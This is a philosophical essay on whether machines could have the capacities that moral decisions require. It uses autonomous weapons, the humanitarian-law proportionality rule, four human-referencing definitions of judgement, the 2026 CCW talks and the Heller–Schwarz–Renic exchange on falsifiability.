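# Specifying the capacities required for moral agency without reference to humans

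## The argument that machines lack a capacity moral decisions require

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, but a thunderstorm is not, however much damage it causes. Whether a machine could be one has become a practical question, partly because armed forces are developing autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. In 2023 the international lawyer Heller wrote in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that fighters had already used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, though he added that it was unclear whether the drones in Ukraine had ever run in that mode.

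Many people think machines should not make decisions of this kind at all, and a large share of their arguments have the same shape:

1. A certain decision requires some capacity, C.
2. Machines lack C.
3. So machines should not make that decision.

Authors disagree about what C is. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision whether to use force", since it has neither morality nor mortality. Daniele Amoroso and colleagues hold that only human decision-making guarantees a full appreciation of what a life is worth. Srđan Korać holds that machines lack free will, as human conscience exercises it. Noel Sharkey argued in 2008 that no sensor could let a robot determine whether the civilian harm from an attack was acceptable, so the decision needs human judgement. Heller quotes all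 of them. Outside the weapons debate, *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) cites other philosophers who argue that AI systems cannot be moral agents because they have no conscious experience. These authors reach the same conclusion by appealing to different capacities, so a machine with free will would still face Sharkey's objection.

The word "requires" also has two senses. A surgeon requires steady hands because operations go wrong without them, but a surgeon with a tremor wouldn't need them if some device let her cut just as well. An apology requires regret in a stricter sense, because words spoken without it are not much of an apology even if they have exactly the effect the speaker wanted. Sharkey's objection resembles the surgeon's case, since he worries that the robot will get the answer wrong. Heyns's resembles the apology, since he thinks the machine falls short even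 if it is more accurate than a human. Philosophers call objections about results consequentialist, and objections that hold whatever the results deontological. A long record of fewer wrongful deaths would therefore partly answer Sharkey's objection but not Heyns's.

"Machines lack C" is also vague about when it applies. Michael Schmitt, who supports the use of autonomous weapons, thought it unlikely "in the near future" that anyone could program a machine to assess robustly what a strike would achieve militarily. That is a forecast about engineering, and it could become outdated. Jarna Petman, another of the writers Heller discusses, doubts that autonomous weapons will ever be able to comply with the rule on civilian harm. A claim about every possible machine needs a reason based on what machines are, which a survey of existing machines can't provide.

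### Moral agents and moral patients

Semler reviews several philosophers' definitions of "moral agent." Some are based on having moral duties, others on acting competently in moral matters, governing oneself, or deserving praise and blame. Semler notes that it seems possible to meet at least some of these criteria without meeting others. Under Semler's own working definition, a moral agent can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for its actions.

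To act for a moral reason is to do something because of a consideration that bears on whether it is right. If two people each find a wallet and return it, one because the owner will be stranded without it and the other because a notice offers a reward, only the first acts for a moral reason. Someone is fit to bear responsibility if others can fairly blame them, praise them or call them to account. A driver who runs a red light is fit for blame, unlike a broken traffic signal.

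A child of six may own up to breaking a vase because it would be unfair for her brother to take the blame. She has acted for a moral reason, yet hardly anyone would hold her responsible for her conduct as they would her mother. The difference between acting for moral reasons and being responsible matters for machines because a lack of each calls for a different remedy. If the problem is that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, legislators might address it by making a commander answerable for every attack the machine carries out. But this would not fix a machine's inability to recognise a reason against firing.

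A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A newborn baby is one, and most people think a dog is too. Someone who kicks a dog for fun wrongs it, but a dog doesn't wrong anyone by biting. Toddlers are also plainly moral patients, though Semler gives them as an example of beings that act but are not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Arguments about machines can easily confuse being a moral agent with being a moral patient, as Heyns does when he pairs morality with mortality. Morality concerns what a machine can do as an agent, while mortality concerns what can happen to it. Showing that a being that cannot die is unable to judge well whether someone else should die takes a further argument.

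### Capacity, performance and falsifiability

A capacity is what a being can do across a range of situations, and a performance is what it did on one occasion. A pupil who copies a correct answer has shown no capacity for arithmetic, and a good pupil with a fever may fail a test but still be able to do the sums. A teacher who wants to know what either pupil can do changes the numbers and gives the test again on another day.

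Heller applies this distinction to humans. He takes a Human Rights Watch scenario in which a soldier comes upon children playing with toy guns while their frightened mother yells at them, and he supposes that the guns look real. In perfect circumstances, a soldier might work out that the children are no threat. But Heller's soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, has recently watched a close friend die, and is surrounded by heavy fighting. He may well shoot. People who say that humans have the capacity for such decisions are right, but that does not settle what this soldier will do. Comparing machines with humans at their best is unfair, but so is comparing a machine's best test results with a tired recruit's worst mistake.

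A claim is falsifiable if people could describe in advance a possible observation that would count against it. If a farmer says that no dog can open his gate, one dog that opens it with its nose refutes him. But he might reply that the dog merely nudged the latch and did not *really* open the gate, and he might say the same whatever any dog did. Then no observation could count against his claim, and it would no longer help anyone decide whether to buy a padlock.

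The claim that a decision requires a capacity C is at least partly a moral principle, like "judges ought to be impartial", which no amount of watching judges would refute. Critics of autonomous weapons may therefore defend it by moral argument alone. The claim that machines lack C, by contrast, seems to be about what certain artefacts can do, and people offer it as a ground for banning them, so one would expect its defenders to be able to describe a machine that would prove them wrong. But if C means "judgement as human beings have it", and being human is part of what that means, then no machine could qualify, whatever its decisions were like. The argument would then depend entirely on showing why the decision requires C in that particular sense.

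A definition of moral agency need not refer to human beings. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical theories into software, describes what Moor, in an often-cited paper, calls the fully ethical agent. Such an agent can make explicit ethical judgements and justify them. At present people count only human beings as fully ethical agents, but the description does not mention human beings, so it leaves open whether a machine has this ability. The description is also rather thin, and Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent.

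### The rule against disproportionate attacks

The dispute about C has concentrated on one rule of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how parties fight an armed conflict. This law accepts that attacks on legitimate military targets will sometimes kill civilians, and its proportionality rule limits that harm. The rule appears in Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions and published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It prohibits any attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or property damage "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 applies the same test to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would fail. Henckaerts and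 Doswald-Beck, in their study of customary humanitarian law, find that state practice has made the rule binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

To apply the proportionality rule, an attacker must estimate the expected harm to civilians and their property, estimate the anticipated military advantage, and judge whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. Because the rule concerns what is "expected" and "anticipated", the law judges a commander's decision by the information reasonably available at the time. A decision can therefore be correct even if the attack does terrible harm, and a wrong decision doesn't become correct because, by luck, nobody was hurt.

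Estimating civilian harm is largely prediction, and armed forces already have methods for it. Military advantage is harder to predict, because it depends on how the rest of the fighting goes. Judging whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage is a different kind of task, because two officers could agree on every prediction and still disagree about it.

A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the international tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, met this difficulty in 2000, when it reviewed NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year. It began with easy cases. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there are knitting socks for soldiers. An air strike on an ammunition dump, on the other hand, does not become unlawful merely because a farmer is ploughing a field in the area. Most cases are less clear, the committee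 wrote, because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". It then listed what remains unsettled even after everyone has agreed to apply the rule:

- what relative value to give to military advantage and to civilian harm;
- what to include in the totals;
- over what stretch of time and space to measure;
- how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces in order to spare civilians.

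The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same values, and suggested using the valuation of the "reasonable military commander". It conceded that such commanders would disagree in close cases, but said that in many others they would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

In 2016 around twenty specialists from sixteen countries met in Quebec to clarify the rule, but they did not arrive at a threshold. According to Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, one expert described a strike expected to kill Islamic State leader al-Baghdadi, two junior commanders and around fifteen civilians, and to damage a nearby school. That expert saw no straight answer. Most of those present were not greatly troubled by this and felt that the law could work while leaving commanders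 some latitude. In a separate discussion about whether the standard is the same for every armed force, some experts said that different militaries had given them radically different answers to the same hypothetical scenario. Gisel also cites the statement in an Israeli military manual that "there is no set formula" for weighing civilian damage against military benefit. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* likewise finds no objective standard of excess in the law.

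Elliot Winter has proposed something close to a formula, in which civilian harm is counted in lives lost or injuries caused, military gain is counted in lives saved or injuries prevented, and the two numbers are compared. Heller, who otherwise defends autonomous weapons, does not accept it. He borrows an example from Jeroen van den Boogaard that weighs vital civilian infrastructure against a single tank with four soldiers. Measuring both in the same unit already involves a value judgement, which the formula was supposed to replace.

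So it is easy to see why critics of autonomous weapons press their argument harder here than on the rule that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians. Much of that task, Heller argues, comes down to recognising objects, and a tester can score a machine on how well it recognises them. Weighing lives against military objectives looks like something no procedure could do. Peter Asaro maintains that the values involved are not fixed, and that the moral judgement itself partly sets them. Petman calls the assessment subjective and thinks the weighing possible only case by case. (Heller's answer is that there is no reason to think human soldiers do it any better.)

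The lack of a formula shows only that nobody can write the answers down beforehand as a ratio of civilians to tanks. It does not identify the capacity that lets a commander reach a good answer, and the examples of the refugee camp and the ammunition dump suggest that at least some cases have one. This leaves open whether anything could refute the claim, as its defenders usually put it, that machines lack the capacity for such a judgement, and whether anyone can state that capacity in a way that applies to every decision-maker, whatever it is made of.

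## Four ways of defining a capacity by the human case, and what could refute each

People who write about autonomous weapons, for or against, describe the capacity C by pointing to human beings in at least four ways:

- by name: the decision needs human judgement;
- by likeness: it needs understanding of the kind that people have of one another;
- by performance: whoever decides must do at least as well as human soldiers do;
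- by an ideal person: whoever decides must decide as a reasonable military commander would.

To see how these differ, suppose engineers build a targeting system, and a military staff college tests it alongside trained officers. In one scenario, an enemy rocket launcher stands beside a clinic, and an informant reports that the patients go home at dusk. The system recommends waiting. When the examiners add that the launcher will fire on a town within minutes, it recommends an immediate strike with a smaller bomb. The examiners don't know whose answers they are reading, and they mark the system's at least as highly as the officers'. Other people then set harder tests, such as recognising a surrender or calling off an attack when a school bus turns into the road, and the system matches or beats the officers on every one. Whether this refutes the claim that machines lack C depends on which of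 the four descriptions the claimant meant.

### Human judgement by name

In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Asaro (2012) describes a duty, which holds in every case, not to let a machine start using lethal force "independently of human determinations" that the force is morally and legally legitimate. In the abstract of the French version, *Droits de l’homme, automatisation et déshumanisation des prises de décisions létales* (2012), he says that humanitarian law implicitly requires human judgement.

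The staff college's results can't count against this, because they show that the system answers well, and Asaro's requirement concerns who answers. In this sense, machines lack human judgement by definition, however well they perform. An opponent therefore has to give legal or moral reasons against the other premise, that the decision requires a human judge. The opponent might point out that Article 57 does not require those who decide upon an attack to be human. Asaro could reply that the drafters in 1977 almost certainly had only people in mind.

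Some campaigners openly accept that their case is of this kind. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* is a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Asaro co-founded, published but did not endorse. Its author had earlier presented a first version of ICRAC's Berlin Statement, which declares it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force. He writes that the signatories never claimed that law, philosophy or science could prove this belief; they were declaring a new principle. He also grants that a machine might sometimes tell fighters from civilians as well as a person can. If poor discrimination were the main worry, he thinks the right response would be regulation and a slow approach until the technology was good enough, not a ban. This argument does not need a test that machines fail. The problem arises when a writer presents "machines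 lack human judgement" as a discovery about what machines can do.

Small changes of wording can turn a report of common opinion into a premise. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, wrote that proportionality "is widely understood to involve distinctively human judgement". He added that the usual readings of the rule rely on notions such as common sense and good faith, and that it remained to be seen how far these could be turned into computer programs. He expected autonomous weapons to satisfy the law in some situations, such as returning fire on a traditional battlefield, but not in others, such as telling a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. So Heyns was reporting a common opinion and leaving the engineering question open. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) cited him as explaining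 that assessing proportionality "requires" distinctively human judgement.

### Likeness to human understanding

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that autonomous weapons would lack the "human qualities" needed to obey humanitarian law. It says that a soldier must understand the intentions behind a person's actions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do this. In 2016, Human Rights Watch added that people read intention from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and that they can do so because they have a unique capacity to identify with other human beings. Heyns lists similar qualities, including common sense, a grasp of the larger picture and a feeling for where events are heading. He adds that decisions over life and death may also call for compassion and intuition, which humans at least might have, while robots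 "definitely do not".

Testers could examine several items on these lists. They could show the imaginary system films of people approaching a checkpoint and ask which of them mean harm. If it does better than experienced soldiers, a critic can answer that it reads faces but doesn't identify with anyone. If engineers then show that it can predict what a terrified stranger will do next, the critic can say that it really lacks common sense, and after that compassion. Human Rights Watch refers to "human traits such as reason and judgment" and concludes that technology is highly unlikely ever to replicate the "full range of inherently human characteristics" that the law demands. Neither phrase limits which traits count, so a critic can always add another.

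Adding a requirement after a success is sometimes fair. A driving examiner who has watched a learner only on sunny afternoons may fairly ask to see her drive at night, because night driving is part of what she must be able to do and he can say what would satisfy him. Similarly, a critic who says a machine lacks common sense may add a requirement if he can say what a machine with common sense would do that this one does not. If he can't, or if he would have named some further feature whatever the machine did, nothing the machine does could refute his claim. He can avoid this by listing every requirement before the test, along with the behaviour that would show the machine meets it.

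Noel Sharkey makes both kinds of claim. Heyns cites him for the point that existing sensors are inadequate, and for the worry that an open-ended rule, applied in complicated circumstances, may lead a robot to behave unexpectedly and kill people. Engineers could in time answer the first point by building better sensors, and a long record of predictable behaviour would count against the second. Neither would answer his 2008 argument about judging whether the harm is acceptable. To make that argument testable, he would have to say what abilities besides good eyesight a person uses to make the judgment. Saying only that people understand one another as people do would not tell the staff college what to test.

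Read more charitably, much of Human Rights Watch's 2016 argument is a forecast that could turn out wrong, and it is hedged with "likely" and "difficult". The organisation says that military advantage depends on the case and that no programmer could foresee every contingency for a machine that "must be programmed in advance". Developers now train many systems on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation, which weakens the second reason, although a trained system may still fail in circumstances unlike anything it learned from. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban before armies acquire the weapons, and for that it needs only to show that success is improbable and failure very harmful. On this reading, the staff college's results would be strong evidence against one of its premises, but it could concede the point and keep its other objections, such as the difficulty of holding anyone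 accountable.

### At least as well as human soldiers

The performance definition comes mostly from people who favour the weapons. Heyns reports their view that a machine should have to do as well as the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard", even if it sometimes makes mistakes. He accepts part of this. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a combatant may shoot at once out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if someone fired on it. He also mentions the argument that if machines came to comply with the law better than people do, armed forces might even have a duty to use them.

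Here the critic claims that machines do worse than human soldiers, and a test at the staff college can refute this. Suppose the test has 200 scenarios, each with an agreed answer, and the officers get 160 right on average while the system gets 170. The claim is then false for those scenarios and those officers. If the system had got 120, the test would not have refuted the claim. Everyone could have described both outcomes before the test began.

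Much depends on which humans take part, since a manufacturer would rather have its machine compared with Heller's exhausted recruit than with rested colonels. Heyns's formulation helps because it refers to the people who would otherwise be deciding. If the machine is going to replace a headquarters staff, it has to be compared with that staff, not with a recruit under fire. The examiners must also decide beforehand how to treat rare disasters. A system might do better than the officers on average and yet, once in 200 cases, recommend bombing a full hospital, which none of them would do. It is reasonable to disqualify the system for that single answer, but the examiners have to adopt that rule before they see the scores.

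Under this definition, if the college improves its teaching and the officers' average rises to 180, the system no longer qualifies, although nothing about it has changed. If the teaching gets much worse, a poor system qualifies. This may not matter to an army choosing between a machine and the officers it has, but it is odd in an account of what a moral decision requires. It is hard to believe that a being's ability to weigh civilian lives depends on how well other people are trained. The college could avoid this problem by writing down the level that good officers reach now and keeping it fixed. Horsepower was fixed in a similar way. The unit began as a comparison with horses, but it now stands for a set rate of work, so an engine's horsepower doesn't depend on how strong horses are today.

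All this assumes that the scenarios have right answers. Whoever writes a scenario knows whether the man at the checkpoint is a fighter, but somebody has to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive. To make that judgment, lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided.

### The reasonable military commander

According to Human Rights Watch, the generally accepted test of proportionality is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign proposed the same standard. Courts use similar imaginary people elsewhere, as when they ask how a reasonable driver would have behaved on an icy road. Human Rights Watch says the appropriate question for a weapon would be whether it made a reasonable targeting determination at the time of its strike, and a machine could pass the test in that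 form.

The organisation doubts that one would, partly because reasonableness is linked to human reason, depends on the situation and lets in ethical considerations. The ICRC has written that these judgements must above all be a matter of common sense and good faith, which Human Rights Watch says many would agree machines cannot possess. Human Rights Watch also raises a different objection, that at the moment of attack the weapon would be "unable to exercise genuine human judgment itself". A system that had made every decision a reasonable commander would make could still fail that requirement. This objection replaces the standard of an ideal person with human judgement by name, and it uses "genuine" in the same way the farmer used "really".

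Suppose the critic keeps to the ideal commander. His claim is refutable if someone can work out what that commander would decide without first asking whether a human or a machine made the decision under review. This is easy in a few cases. The reasonable commander does not bomb the refugee camp where people are knitting socks, so a machine or a general that bombs it is wrong. For less obvious cases, the college could ask a panel of experienced commanders to record their verdicts before they see anyone's answers. ICRAC's essay argues that real commanders have little objective basis for calling harm excessive beyond past examples and court decisions, which a programmer could put in a database. Commanders take care, in theory, because others may later review what they did. The essay suggests that a machine might satisfy the rule if reviewers found its decisions reasonable as consistently as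 they find human ones.

A panel of real commanders can still fall short of the ideal. Its members might all value civilians of another nationality too little, and a reasonable commander would then disagree with every one of them. Anyone who says this about a particular panel should give a reason, such as a fact the members overlooked or a principle they would accept in other cases. Not every scenario has exactly one right answer, either. Human Rights Watch itself cites the view that the rule allows a "fairly broad margin of judgment", so a fair examiner would accept more than one decision in some scenarios, whoever made it.

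Human officers can fail this test too. Lawyers would have little use for a standard that every commander met automatically, and Heller's exhausted recruit probably doesn't meet it. So a critic cannot argue that machines lack C because they sometimes decide unreasonably, unless he accepts that many soldiers lack it too. He could instead argue that machines fail more often or in worse ways, but then he needs figures for both machines and soldiers.

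### The capacity and the standard of correctness

All four descriptions mention human beings, but the staff college's results bear on them differently. The results can refute a claim about performance outright, but not a claim about human judgement by name. So mentioning humans does not alone make a claim unfalsifiable. It matters more whether the description identifies something people could look for in a being that isn't human.

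Such a description can refer to humans in two places, the capacity (what the decision-maker must be able to do) and the standard of correctness (what makes a decision right or wrong). English spelling has a human standard, since only the habits of English speakers make "receive" right and "recieve" wrong, but the capacity to spell isn't limited to humans, because a computer program can do it. In a marathon, the standard is distance and time, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, but the entrants must be people on foot.

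Asaro's requirement of human judgement defines the capacity by reference to humans, as the marathon example does, and so do the lists of human traits. The comparison with soldiers does this too, but only to set how much of the capacity is enough. The reasonable military commander is part of the standard of correctness, as the habits of English speakers are.

Confusing the two places leads to mistakes on both sides of the debate. Even if "excessive" simply means what a reasonable human commander would find excessive, it doesn't follow that only a human can tell what is excessive. Human Rights Watch comes close to drawing this conclusion when it cites the link between reasonableness and human reason as a ground for doubting that a machine could act reasonably. The conclusion needs a further premise, though there may be a good one. A joke is funny because people laugh at it, and a man who has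 never laughed might be bad at guessing which new jokes will work. Applying the proportionality rule to a new case may likewise take someone who shares the reactions behind it. But this is a claim about a capacity, and it can be tested, just as one could test the man by giving him new jokes and checking his guesses.

A machine's correct answers would not refute Asaro, and defenders of the weapons who think they would are making the opposite mistake. He could accept every answer as correct and still hold that a human being has to give it. He also holds that the moral judgement partly sets the values involved. On that view, who makes the judgement would partly determine whether it is correct. A defender would then have to ask who is entitled to set those values, and could not use a test score to decide.

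### The wording in the United Nations talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for restricting arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. A CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but delegates did not agree on what it meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions put to them in 2025, including whether people could exercise this judgement indirectly, before the system selects a target on its own.

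At the group's last session, in late August and early September 2026, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead, so that "human" describes only the judgement. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records why the word order mattered to delegates. The United Kingdom welcomed the change, saying that human mechanisms are just one part of the control that armed forces need, while human judgement in applying the law is critical. Israel had objected to the old phrase because it could suggest that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Greece could accept it because it read the text as making clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh warned against letting human involvement become merely remote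 or procedural.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But it complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which no longer mentioned ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it did not take the phrase about control and human judgment to set any new legal standard.

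The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC said it regretted that the conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for at the General Assembly the month before.

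Of the four definitions, the September wording uses the one by name. It calls the judgement human without comparing it with how soldiers perform or listing the traits that make it human. But here, unlike in Human Rights Watch's argument, the phrase sets a rule that humans must judge, which doesn't imply that machines couldn't. The staff college's results would no more refute that rule than a perfect autopilot would refute a rule that a pilot must sit in the cockpit. Governments do need a reason for such a rule, and Panama's delegate gave one, saying that human control is necessary for determining who is legally responsible if a weapon's operation leads to a war crime. That reason would hold even if machines judged extremely well.

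Several delegations did say what the human must be able to do. The ICRC's delegate said existing law requires users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons. Canada understood judgement as the human role in determining what must be done for the anticipated effects of an attack to comply with the law. Without the word "human", these statements would be the start of a functional specification, which describes what a decision-maker takes in and produces, regardless of what it is made of. The experts already describe the weapons this way. Hours before they adopted the report, the chair recorded their understanding that the text covers a system because of what it "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended it for.

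The delegates also disagree about when the human has to judge. Israel told the meeting that people might exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, or the planning and activation of a mission. On that view, an officer who sets the limits in the morning has judged the strike that the weapon carries out in the afternoon. Singapore doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. But Human Rights Watch had argued in 2016 that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack, so a commander who weighs it at deployment relies on other people's predictions of what the machine will do. If a bus full of civilians arrives at noon, the officer's judgement did not take it into account, and only the machine could detect that the balance has changed.

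## The charge of unfalsifiability and the replies to it

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) asked how anyone could find out whether a computer makes important decisions well. Moor, the philosopher whose "fully ethical agent" Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss, held that a computer's level of ability at an intellectual task is essentially an empirical matter on which people can gather evidence. For most tasks, he added, nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match human beings. He thought both enthusiasts and sceptics had gone beyond the evidence. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two early AI researchers, had predicted in 1958 that machines would in the "visible future" handle the whole range of problems that human minds do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded in 1972 that significant further progress was extremely unlikely.

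### Competence as something to find out

Some people object that computers don't decide anything. Moor grants that picking a card at random is deciding only in a thin sense, and that deciding in the full sense means looking at the possible courses of action, weighing them and choosing on that basis. But he thinks some computers already did this. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and adjusted the formula as it gained experience, until it beat a champion. Deciding also doesn't have to be conscious, since people choose their clothes or steer through heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

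Asaro also separates the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. Many people may be able to make the decisions a president makes, but only one person at a time has the authority. His requirement of a human judge concerns authority, so a machine's test results can't refute it.

A record of results is sometimes enough evidence of ability. If a gambler keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain his choices. But people often decide under what Moor calls fuzzy standards, which make it hard to sort decisions into correct and incorrect ones. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were right, though a colleague can check the reasons for each. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, worked under such standards, using more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections. A doctor could ask it why it was requesting a piece of information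 or how it had reached a conclusion. In an early evaluation, experts accepted 75 per cent of its recommendations, and in some cases they disagreed among themselves. Deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive is more like grading than betting, so on this account a tester would need the machine's reasons as well as its answers.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had denied that such evidence could settle the matter. He wrote that computers ought not to act as judges or psychiatrists, because they would reach even correct decisions "always and necessarily" on a basis that no human being should accept. Moor replied that this confuses being uninformed with being incompetent. A visiting doctor may know little about a community and still treat its sick better than anyone who grew up there. A computer might one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of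 justice. Perhaps none ever will, but that isn't a necessary truth. Moor's reply works as far as Weizenbaum was claiming that computers must judge badly. It doesn't fully answer his other claim, that a correct verdict reached on an unacceptable basis is still unacceptable. Against that claim, Moor can only ask for an argument that a computer's basis must be unacceptable, and he finds none.

Perhaps even a competent computer should not make some decisions, and he considers three rules for limiting its role. He rejects a rule against giving computers any decision that people want to make themselves, because a computer might save many lives by diagnosing illness better than people do. He rejects a rule against giving them decisions that people make better, because some work is so dangerous or dull that it is worth having a computer do it slightly worse. He also rejects the rule that people must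 always be able to override computers. If computers drove cars far more safely than people do, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, there would be a good case for preventing passengers from doing so.

Moor reserves one kind of decision for people: computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. People judge every other decision by these values and have nothing further to judge the values by. They also want computers to serve human ends, so they have reason to stop a computer from putting, say, the welfare of computers first. The prohibition is a moral claim, not a prediction that computers would choose values badly, so no record of good decisions would refute it.

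He expected the prohibition to exclude little, because people rarely change their basic goals. It might exclude more when applied to the proportionality rule. The first unsettled question on the ICTY committee's list was the relative value of military advantage and civilian harm, which looks very much like a priority among basic values. If a government fixed that priority in advance, a machine that applied it would be carrying out a human choice. But if nobody has fixed it and each strike partly settles it, as Asaro thinks, the prohibition seems to cover the strike.

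### The exchange in the *Harvard National Security Journal*

Heller's 2023 article revived the dispute over whether the claim about machines is open to evidence. Heller argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who sees the situation accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts on his decisions. He used the exhausted recruit to illustrate how far real soldiers fall short of this. He also cited experiments, including a 1993 study by Bruce Perrin and two colleagues in which air-defence officers gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusions and remembered more of it. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Given such findings, critics can't take human competence for granted, but the findings don't show how well a machine would do.

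In 2023, Heller accused only some critics of holding an unfalsifiable view. He wrote that the objection that it is wrong for a machine to kill a human being cannot be disproved, because it is an article of faith. He treated a second objection, that machines will never comply with humanitarian law as well as soldiers do, as an empirical claim.

In May 2025 the journal published two replies. Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and an ethicist who both belong to ICRAC, make a moral argument and a practical one. The moral argument is that machines cannot understand the meaning of killing, so nobody should let a machine decide to kill. Heller had answered such arguments by saying that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, since they carry out targeting rules that people wrote. Schwarz and Renic respond that the machine still takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement, whether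 or not one calls what it does deciding.

Schwarz and Renic's practical argument is about existing weapons. Heller had cited one company's figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy at classifying photographs of consumer goods, and another's figure of nearly 95 per cent certainty at recognising certain guns. Schwarz and Renic point out that the figure for guns came from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls. They also describe Project Maven, an American targeting program in which a person may approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. They expect war fought by people and such systems together to be less humane than war is now. They concede that better data and hardware will probably fix some of the faults, but say that others may remain and call the matter an open question.

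Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapon systems (AWS), because armies mostly combine people with machines, which makes it increasingly difficult to separate human errors from machine errors. She cites a report about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, in which a source said personnel spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. She adds that complying with the law takes "contextual and evaluative judgements" as well as the ability to recognise objects. She also quotes the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, who thinks that people who ask whether machines could "comply better" mistake an algorithm's output for human judgement.

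Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered both replies. He says that the question of compliance is "strictly relational". Using an autonomous weapon is permissible in a given combat situation only if it can comply with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers, and the state that wants to use it has to show that it can. He thinks machines may well meet this standard in the air and at sea in the near future, but in dense cities perhaps not for decades, or ever. If they can't make war less harmful, he says, he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban. His belief that machines will one day do better is a prediction that might turn out wrong, so "at least my position is falsifiable". He charges that his critics' position is not, because they hold that humans are superior to machines "now and forever".

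### Moral claims and forecasts

The charge fits part of what the critics say. If a machine must not decide to kill because it cannot grasp what killing means, no number of correct strikes would show that it may. But this is no defect in a moral claim, any more than it is in the principle that judges ought to be impartial. Heller relies on a moral claim too. He says that his argument is consequentialist and therefore empirical, but only part of it is. It is a value, which no battlefield could confirm, that war should cause as few civilian deaths and as little needless suffering as possible. (He also assumes that compliance with humanitarian law is the best way to achieve this. Evidence could bear on that assumption, and he admits it isn't self-evident.)

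A moral claim needs reasons instead of a test, and argument can defeat it. In 2023 Heller wrote that the moral objections cannot be rebutted, and that one either accepts their premises or rejects them. Yet he spends many pages rebutting them, and does it rather well. He reports the ICRC's argument that killing is ethical only if the attacker's intention is directly linked to the outcome, which it arguably isn't when a weapon finds its own target. He replies that the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and that infantry have long fired on places where they only suspect an enemy. Anyone who accepts those practices has to find a relevant difference or give up the principle. Schwarz and Renic say the difference is that such fire has a person behind it who understands the act of violence and can take responsibility for it. Heller would say that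 a person also programs and launches the autonomous weapon.

The forecast that machines will keep breaking the law more often than soldiers is open to evidence. Schwarz and Renic's points about thin data and brittle systems support it, and good results from realistic trials would count against it. Heller says they never make this forecast explicitly, almost certainly because it would commit them to supporting the weapons if it proved wrong. They don't say outright that machines will never comply as well as soldiers, but they do say that war with these systems is likely to be less humane. They also call the future of the technology an open question, so they can hardly believe that it will always be inferior. Earlier in the same essay, Heller says he doesn't know whether his critics reject the comparison or merely expect machines to do worse, so he can't conclude that nothing would change their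 minds.

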